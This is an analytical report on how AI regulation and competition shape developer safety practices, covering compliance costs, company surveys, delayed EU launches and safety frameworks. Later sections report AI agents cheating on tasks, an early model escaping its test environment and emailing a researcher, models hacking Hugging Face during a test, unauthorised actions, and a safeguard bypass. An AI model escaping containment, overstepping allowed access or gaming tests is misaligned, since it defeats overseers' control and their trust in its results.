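Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT is in some ways easier to study than the AI Act. The data protection authority imposed it suddenly at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later, so researchers can compare Italy with neighbouring countries that kept access. But a month is too short to affect many investments or new companies, and studies of the ban measure the effect of losing one product rather than the cost of complying with a safety law.

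The effects of the US state laws are harder to study, partly because the laws are so new. Developers also sell nationwide, so companies based in other states, such as Texas, are not a proper comparison group. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below the laws' revenue threshold, but very few companies are near it.

None of these studies of AI regulation measures whether AI became safer. Some of the GDPR research did measure the benefit that lawmakers wanted. Websites shared data with fewer suppliers, at least for a while, and Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Similar research on AI would need safety data from before the law applied. Incident reports would be a poor measure because many companies have to file them only once the law applies, and an increase could mean either more accidents or more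 honest reporting. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models since before the AI Act's duties began, so its results may be more useful. Researchers would still have to allow for models becoming more capable and better at recognising when they are being tested.

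## Surveys, cost estimates and delayed launches

Most estimates of what the AI Act costs a company are based on a single 2021 study, done when the law was still a proposal. Companies have also described the Act's effects in surveys, but groups that want lighter rules paid for some of the best-known ones.

### What a high-risk system costs

The European Commission ordered *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) to support its proposal. The researchers estimated the cost of making one high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, comply with the planned rules, assuming the system cost €170,000 to develop.

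| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information provision | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues expected this extra cost to fall by about 36% by 2025, to roughly €18,700, because companies would do some of the work without a law and get faster with practice. Outside certification would add €16,800 to €23,000, though the final Act lets most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems do their own assessments.

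The largest item is a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. A company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it, but could use it for several products. The study left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, so it probably underestimates the costs for small companies with no legal staff.

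*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a lower range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, which it attributes to the Commission without naming a document. According to Mills, the range applies to systems already covered by product-safety and quality-management rules, so it presumably excludes the cost of a new quality system. Adding the cost of certification to the study's €18,700 gives €35,500 to €41,700. The top of that range is close to €40,400, but this may be a coincidence.

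The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) still uses the 2021 figures. It puts the cost of documentation and information at about €8,000 per system, the sum of two rows in the table. It also repeats an earlier estimate that all providers of high-risk systems together would pay at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

The document adds that costs would be 34% higher without technical standards, an argument for postponing the duties. This figure comes from a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. Of those that answered the question, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, 26.67% expected 20–50%, and the other 40% gave no figure. The Commission seems to have used 80% for the first group and the midpoints for the next two:

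0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 = 34

This average is correct only if the 40% who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to 57%. The survey had 44 respondents, but these exact percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 of them answered this question.

### Where the biggest figures come from

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF, published much higher estimates. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also estimated that the Act could cost a small or medium-sized business up to €400,000 for one high-risk system.

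CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, objected that Mueller had misused its work. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggests that the €400,000 was the most expensive quality system (€330,000) plus a year's maintenance (€71,400). An EU official told Tech Monitor that the underlying estimate came from an expert on medical devices and was for a company of 100 people starting from nothing.

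Commission staff, by contrast, left quality systems out of their own impact assessment. According to WIRED's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they did so because most companies making AI systems, they said, already had a quality system. That is more plausible for a manufacturer of medical devices than for a new software company, which could face costs close to Mueller's estimate.

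The €31 billion estimate is harder to defend. According to CEPS, Mueller probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting this would reduce the figure to about €3.1 billion over five years, or about €2 billion after excluding work that companies would do anyway.

Higher estimates are still in use. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association, said a small or medium-sized company could pay €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, or €600,000 initially if certification and staff were included. Its opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, cites a German AI Association study with figures of €300,000 a year for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. These add up to €600,000, so the initial cost of €600,000 appears to include an annual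 cost.

### Estimates for frontier developers

Compliance looks much cheaper in relation to the cost of a frontier model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the extra cost of evaluations, documentation and quality management:

| Training compute | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
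| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The estimate assumes that a developer already tests its models for dangerous behaviour and needs five more people for three to five months, plus outside evaluators. It covers the draft the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which differs from the final Act and the Code of Practice. It leaves out the cost of protecting a model against theft, which could be large.

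The Future Society used its estimate to argue for stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure, just as trade associations have a reason to prefer high ones. But even if the Code cost ten times that estimate, it would be only 4.2% of the investment in a model at 10²⁵ FLOP and 0.7% at 10²⁶.

Delaying a launch could cost a developer far more than the paperwork. If waiting for test results cost a company with Anthropic's revenue 1% of one quarter's sales, it would lose $170 million, more than 100 times the estimated cost of compliance at 10²⁶ FLOP.

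Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, focuses on fines instead. She notes that seven of the 12 developers likely to have passed the EU's upper threshold are American and only one is European. The Act fines only companies that break it, but it bases fines on worldwide revenue, so a diversified company's fine could be very large relative to its AI business. Microsoft, for example, had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. A 3% fine would be $8.5 billion, or 65% of that AI revenue. Nagrath cites the 7% ceiling for prohibited practices, which would come to $19.7 billion.

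### The same cost for a start-up and a leading laboratory

Suppose a ten-person company has annual revenue of €1 million and a leading laboratory has €61 billion, roughly Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Each has to bring one high-risk system into line with the Act:

| Cost | Ten-person company | Leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The five requirements, €29,277 | 2.9% of revenue | 0.00005% |
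| A new quality system, €330,000 | 33% | 0.0005% |

The start-up and the laboratory pay the same amount, but as a share of revenue the start-up's cost is 61,000 times the laboratory's. If the start-up keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the quality system alone would use up more than three years of profit.

The original Act allowed a simplified quality system only for companies with fewer than ten employees, so this start-up would have had one employee too many to qualify. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus proposal extended this option to all small and medium-sized companies. The Commission estimated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit. Simplification reduces the start-up's disadvantage, but even a €1,000 cost would be a larger share of its revenue than the full €330,000 is of the laboratory's.

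Exemptions can reverse the pattern. Suppose the duties that California, New York and Illinois impose only on large frontier developers cost $9 million a year in total. That is an invented figure, made up of $4 million for ten staff and $5 million for an audit:

| Frontier developer's annual revenue | Cost of the extra duties | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | None | 0% |
| $499 million | None | 0% |
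| $501 million | $9 million | 1.8% |
| $68 billion | $9 million | 0.013% |

The largest developer now pays a bigger share than the smallest, but a company that has just crossed the threshold bears the heaviest burden. A company with revenue of $499 million might delay a sale to stay below the threshold, though a fast-growing company would gain little from the delay.

The EU's compute threshold has no revenue test, but it excludes most small companies because few can afford to train a model above it. Based on The Future Society's figures, a hypothetical developer with revenue of $200 million and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would spend about 0.6% of its revenue on compliance.

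Small companies also face lower maximum fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. The limit for larger companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized ones it is whichever is lower. For the ten-person company that is €30,000, far less than the price of a new quality system. The company might be tempted to risk the fine, although officials can also order its product off the market.

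### What companies say in surveys

AI associations from seven European countries surveyed 113 start-ups in 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. ActuIA, a French news site, reported that 51% expected the law to slow their AI development and about 12% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI. Nearly 16% expected to benefit.

Half of the start-ups expected to pay €160,000 to €330,000. This only weakly supports the 2021 study, because the survey may have influenced their answers with the study's own figures. The top of the range matches the study's highest price for a quality system, and ActuIA's summary suggests that the survey gave start-ups this range and asked whether they expected to pay more. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, especially on an unfamiliar subject, and 35% of these start-ups hadn't known about the law before the survey.

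About a third of respondents classified their own system as high-risk, compared with the Commission's assumption of 5% to 15%. The Commission may have underestimated the share, but worried companies may also have been more likely to respond. Suppose a law delays 200 of 1,000 companies. If 30% of the delayed companies answer a survey and only 10% of the others do, 60 of the 140 answers (43%) will come from delayed companies, more than twice their true share of 20%.

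A larger pair of surveys, published in October 2025, covered more than 1,000 small technology companies in the EU, Britain and the United States. The polling firm TechnoMetrica ran them for The App Association, a trade group that blames Europe's "regulate first, innovate later" approach for slow access to AI. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple, which has disputes with EU regulators, provided more than half of the association's funding.

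Jones (2025) reported in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, an article for the news site Semafor, that regulation had delayed product development at nearly 60% of the European companies surveyed. One-third of European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60% had not.

But 44% of the American companies also reported delays from regulation, although the US has no law like the AI Act. The difference of about 15 percentage points is a better guide to Europe's disadvantage than the 60% figure. The AI Act alone can't explain even this gap, because its rules for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect and the European group included companies from Britain, which has no AI law. Jones wrote that companies changed features largely because of data handling and safety checks, which suggests that data protection law was at least partly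 responsible.

In The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), 46% of respondents reported "minor" delays in getting AI tools compared with other regions, and 14% reported "significant" ones. The association's press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, combined these into 60% with delayed access, although about three-quarters of those delays were minor. The association put the average cost of delays at $109,000 to $375,000 a year per company, but few small companies can know what they would have earned from an earlier launch.

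The Commission got a milder response when it asked small and medium-sized companies in autumn 2025 about difficulties with the AI Act. The most common difficulty, cited by 30%, was uncertainty about which rules applied. Only 12% cited a lack of resources, and 8% cited bureaucracy or duplicated procedures. The Commission also had an interest in the result, since it was preparing to simplify the law but keep it.

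### Products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products did arrive late in the EU, or not at all:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Missed the wide international launch of May 2023, arrived in July | Data protection |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Planned for mid-2024, arrived in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can process images | Licence excluded EU residents and companies from September 2024 | Data protection |
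| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US launch | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, over two months after the US launch | No specific law |

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they cannot have directly caused any of these decisions. Companies may still have been cautious about rules they knew were coming.

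The evidence that data protection rules delayed launches is strongest for Bard and Meta AI, because a regulator intervened in both cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in June 2023 that Google had not given it enough information about Bard. A year later, the commission asked Meta to delay training AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta then postponed the launch of its assistant.

Meta's reason for withholding the Llama models is less clear. It told the news site Axios that the problem was data protection law, not the AI Act, but it planned to offer the models in Britain, which has nearly the same data protection law. Meta may have expected British regulators to interpret the law more favourably. It may also have hoped that withholding the models would put pressure on European regulators.

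Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to let competitors' products work with their own. Apple said this requirement could force it to weaken privacy and security. It released the same features on Macs in the EU in October 2024, and the Act's rules covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. This supports Apple's explanation, since data protection law and the AI Act treat the two devices alike. But the features did not work in French, German, Italian or Spanish until the update that brought them to European iPhones, so many Europeans would have had to wait anyway.

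OpenAI also withheld Sora from Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act doesn't apply. A shortage of computing power may have been part of the reason, since high demand at the launch led OpenAI to temporarily stop accepting new users.

If a developer released a model in Britain and Switzerland after August 2025 but withheld it from the EU, that would be a clearer sign of the AI Act's influence. Data protection law wouldn't explain the difference, because all three have similar laws, and neither would the Digital Markets Act if it didn't cover the developer.

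## What developers have done about safety under competition and under law

The leading developers wrote safety rules for themselves before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three frameworks now allow for the possibility that a rival will be less careful.

### Frameworks that depend on rivals

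OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. In April 2025 OpenAI announced an exception. It may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after meeting four conditions:

- It confirms that the risks have really changed.
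- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose criminals need only one unguarded model to attempt an attack, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year whenever at least one is available. After one developer releases an unguarded model, a second can drop its own safeguards without raising that risk. The first can then argue that restoring its safeguards would not lower the risk, because the second model is still available. Each developer is right about its own effect, but together they cause the entire risk. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival rules out this extreme case, but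 its safeguards could still fall to just above the rival's.

Google DeepMind applies similar reasoning to its ordinary release decisions. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, it assumes that releasing another adds little risk. It also argues that some protections are much less effective unless every developer adopts them. Google DeepMind (2025) made this point about the theft of model weights in February 2025, months before the EU's duties began, so the argument is not just a reaction to the law. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the latest changes but criticised the company's reliance on its own judgement.

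Anthropic made the biggest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor quoted an executive saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

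Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. They also depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
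|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong protections | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
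| A close competitor has weak protections | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation that most worries people who study AI races. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so. On 10 November 2026 it announced in an amended share prospectus that it had reached the threshold for faster progress, based on what it expected from future models. Its promises to delay probably still don't apply, because its closest rivals are only a few months away and are unlikely to all have strong protections.

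Competition best explains why Anthropic abandoned the pledge, since that is the reason the company gave. The law may also have contributed, because California had begun to enforce published frameworks less than two months earlier, which made rigid promises riskier.

### Measurements by outsiders

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and four more joined later. After the deadline, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, listed published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. The promise was voluntary, so the other eight faced no penalty. The count does not measure how good the frameworks are or whether the companies follow them.

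The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, tries to measure quality in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The July edition came out just before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began, which allows a rough comparison:

| Company | Grade, July 2025 | Grade, December 2025 | EU Code of Practice, August 2025 |
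|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Signed |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | Signed |
| xAI | D | D | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | D | D | Refused |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | D | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | F | D | Did not sign |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− | Did not sign |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which signed the Code, improved their grades slightly, but the largest gains went to two Chinese companies that hadn't signed. If the Code had quickly made companies safer, the signatories should have improved the most. This is only weak evidence against the Code, because the institute changed some of its indicators and the second edition covered only about three months after the duties began. A company can also raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does.

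Gray Swan, a security start-up, measures behaviour instead of documents. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks, based on repeated runs of 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

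Google's two models are nearly as far apart as the best and worst in the table, so a developer's framework is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. Customers have reason to care about cheating, since an agent that fakes a result hasn't done the work they paid for. If market pressure improves any kind of safety, it should reduce cheating, but it hasn't done so evenly. Some of the low scores may come from models recognising the tests.

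### Before and after the duties began

Some developers took costly precautions before the law required them. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Lawmakers then copied much of what the leading companies were doing. CSIS found that the state bills closest to industry practice became law, while the strictest ones failed. Comparing the leading companies before and after these laws will therefore tend to show little change, even if the laws later stop them from weakening their precautions.

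The laws could have a greater effect on the timing of safety disclosures. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model. xAI published its report on Grok 4 about six weeks after release, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Since January 2026 California has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

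Twenty-six companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice by the time the duties began in August 2025, including Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral as well as the three graded above. Meta declined to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Signing was an easy way to show compliance for a company that already had a safety framework and European customers, so it is weak evidence that such a company changed how it worked.

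The clearest change is that some developers now address their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, including those under the EU AI Act, while its older framework still describes the company's own approach, which may go further than the law. Anthropic also handles California's requirements in a separate document. METR (2025) published a template that marks which passages a developer needs for the EU Code, which for California, and which are good practice. Separate documents may limit legal risk, because a company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the one that California enforces.

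In an early dispute over California's law, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the passage requiring them applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

### Why documents and practice can differ

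A company can rewrite its policy without changing how it treats its current models. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain or improve them. Anthropic said it feared a situation in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, but that this had not yet happened, so the change mattered mainly for future decisions.

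Practice can also change while the policy stays the same. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic paused some training, postponed its next model and adopted a new waiting period, but on 2 December it still listed the July version of its policy as current. Someone who read only the successive versions of the policy would have seen a retreat in February and missed the greater caution later in the year.

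Companies also assess their own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The company wanted the system to match the combined efforts of hundreds of outsiders paid to look for such weaknesses. This seems a real improvement, but Anthropic set the goal and the deadline and judged the result itself.

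### The Mythos case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners, although no AI law stopped it from selling the model to the public. Mythos had found software flaws, some of which had survived decades of human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* also describes a test in which an early version escaped from its restricted environment, reached the internet and emailed the researcher to report its success.

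Caution explains this better than rivalry, since Anthropic gave up most of the possible sales. Reputation was probably a motive too, because calling a model too powerful to release advertises it. But customers don't always reward restraint. Earlier in the year, the US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then signed deals with rivals that accepted fewer restrictions on how it could use their models.

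Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order that would require companies to prove that models with major security implications were safe before releasing them. But the order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities as Mythos but blocked dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The company had kept those abilities off the general market for nine weeks.

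On 10 June someone published a method that allegedly bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor flaws that were already known. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration reportedly asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that Amodei resisted.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

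The legal basis for the Commerce Department's order was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had said in three opinions, published from 2009 to 2014, that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, so other developers couldn't read exactly what the government had objected to.

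The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted a post on X in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

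Anthropic promised to give the government future models to test before release. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. Legal force best explains the shutdown, because Anthropic resisted a request and then obeyed an order. The promises also had a commercial motive. Bove noted that the company was preparing to sell shares, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products.

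Unlike a rule that applies to every developer, the order kept one company's best models off the market while its rivals went on selling theirs, but it may have influenced the rivals too. On 26 June, another developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The government's scheme was voluntary, but developers had a strong reason to cooperate because they had just seen a competitor's best models taken off the market.

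### Pauses in training

The next delays followed accidents. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

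Both companies also spent money and staff time on the problem. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system to block attempts to escape from tests and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work, and that product teams stopped developing new features.

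Reputation probably explains these pauses better than law, since the companies acted soon after embarrassing incidents and no law set how long the pauses lasted. Nolan described the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they would lose customers.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta added to the pressure by signing an open letter that asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Developers have good reason to listen to their employees because skilled staff are scarce.

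Amodei argues that recruitment can create a "race to the top". He says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies often become more interested in the practice. This could explain why rivals copy visible practices such as safety frameworks, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, generally likes this effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so he thinks rivals could match them and still be unsafe.

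Anthropic went further in November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic also promised an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused general releases of new advanced models.

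Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so this could be a real sacrifice. Outsiders can't easily tell, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started training and what it did with its chips in the meantime. Better protection against theft also protects Anthropic's investment. In the race models of Fudenberg and Koh, a company's rivals slow down in response only if they can see that it has slowed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan something similar, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

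### Moonshot's training data

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). The model probably kept most of its hacking ability because ordinary programming skills also help with hacking.

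Removing training data makes particular sense for an open-weight model. The developer can't recall the model after publishing it, and users can often strip out safeguards added at the end of training. To teach the model what the removed data covered, users would have to find new data and train it further.

Chinese law did not clearly require this step. China proposed export controls a week before the release, partly to prevent misuse, but Moonshot would have chosen most of its training data before then. More likely, the company wanted to reassure officials and foreign customers. The step seems to have hurt its competitive position little, since the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in early December.

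### What METR saw and the public did not

Competition can also lead developers to withhold evidence about safety. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

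This may be a good reason to redact the evidence. If the evidence shows how to automate AI research, publishing it could intensify the race. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, and its policy allows it to withhold information for either purpose, so outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more.

METR's access still seems to have been useful. After seeing the internal data, METR said that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for faster progress, although it may have been about to make the announcement anyway.

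Reaching the threshold also strengthens outside review. If Anthropic redacts so much of a future risk report on highly capable models that readers can't judge its conclusions, its policy requires at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic to see an almost complete version and comment publicly. But this commitment is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change it.

### The European Commission's questions

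In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

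These questions are early evidence that the Commission is using its role under the AI Act, but they don't show that the Act has made models safer. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their new monitoring by early September, so the questions didn't cause it. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun in August, and the prospect of an investigation may have encouraged both companies to act, but the incidents would have given them a strong reason to do so even without the Act.

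In an open letter, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, to impose fines or remove models from the market. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

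## How competition has changed the laws

Competition may weaken laws as well as companies' own safety rules. Developers lobby against requirements they think would help their rivals, and governments worry that strict rules will drive AI companies elsewhere. The histories of recent bills offer some evidence of both.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was stricter than any of the state laws now in force. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a computing cost of at least $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even strong European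 supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

AI developers disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI had called for licences for powerful models in 2023, but in August 2024 it warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and said Congress should regulate AI instead. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after some were made, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was trying to catch up with all of them, supported the bill.

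OpenAI's warning appealed to competition between states. The argument was not strong because, as Wiener pointed out, the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. A developer could avoid the bill only by giving up its Californian customers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His veto message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that a law aimed at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Yet the next law, SB 53, reserves its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. An early version would have required the attorney general to propose a solution to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but lawmakers dropped that provision. Newsom signed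 SB 53 even though it did not resolve his main objection to the earlier bill, so the burden on the industry probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggests.

### What lawmakers removed, and where audits returned

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
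| Duties on computing providers | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ban on releasing models that are too risky | Included | Absent | In an earlier version, then removed | Absent |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Required | Added in July 2025, then removed | In an earlier version, then removed | Required yearly |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Included | In an earlier version, then removed | Included |

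The history of proposals to require outside evaluation is the best evidence that industry pressure mattered. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from AI experts, who recommended both outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 kept the protection, which places little burden on developers, but only requires them to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. In New York, according to CSIS, mandatory evaluation met "fierce opposition" before lawmakers removed it. The shortage of qualified evaluators also gave lawmakers a practical reason to delay a requirement.

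New York also lowered its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with New York quickly moving towards the milder law once California had settled on it. California's law, the first to succeed, seems to have limited what New York could require. This differs from a race to the bottom because New York did not try to undercut California and even added a supervisory office that California lacks.

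Some changes made the bills stricter. SB 53 added loss of control to the risks that developers must consider, and its final version lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

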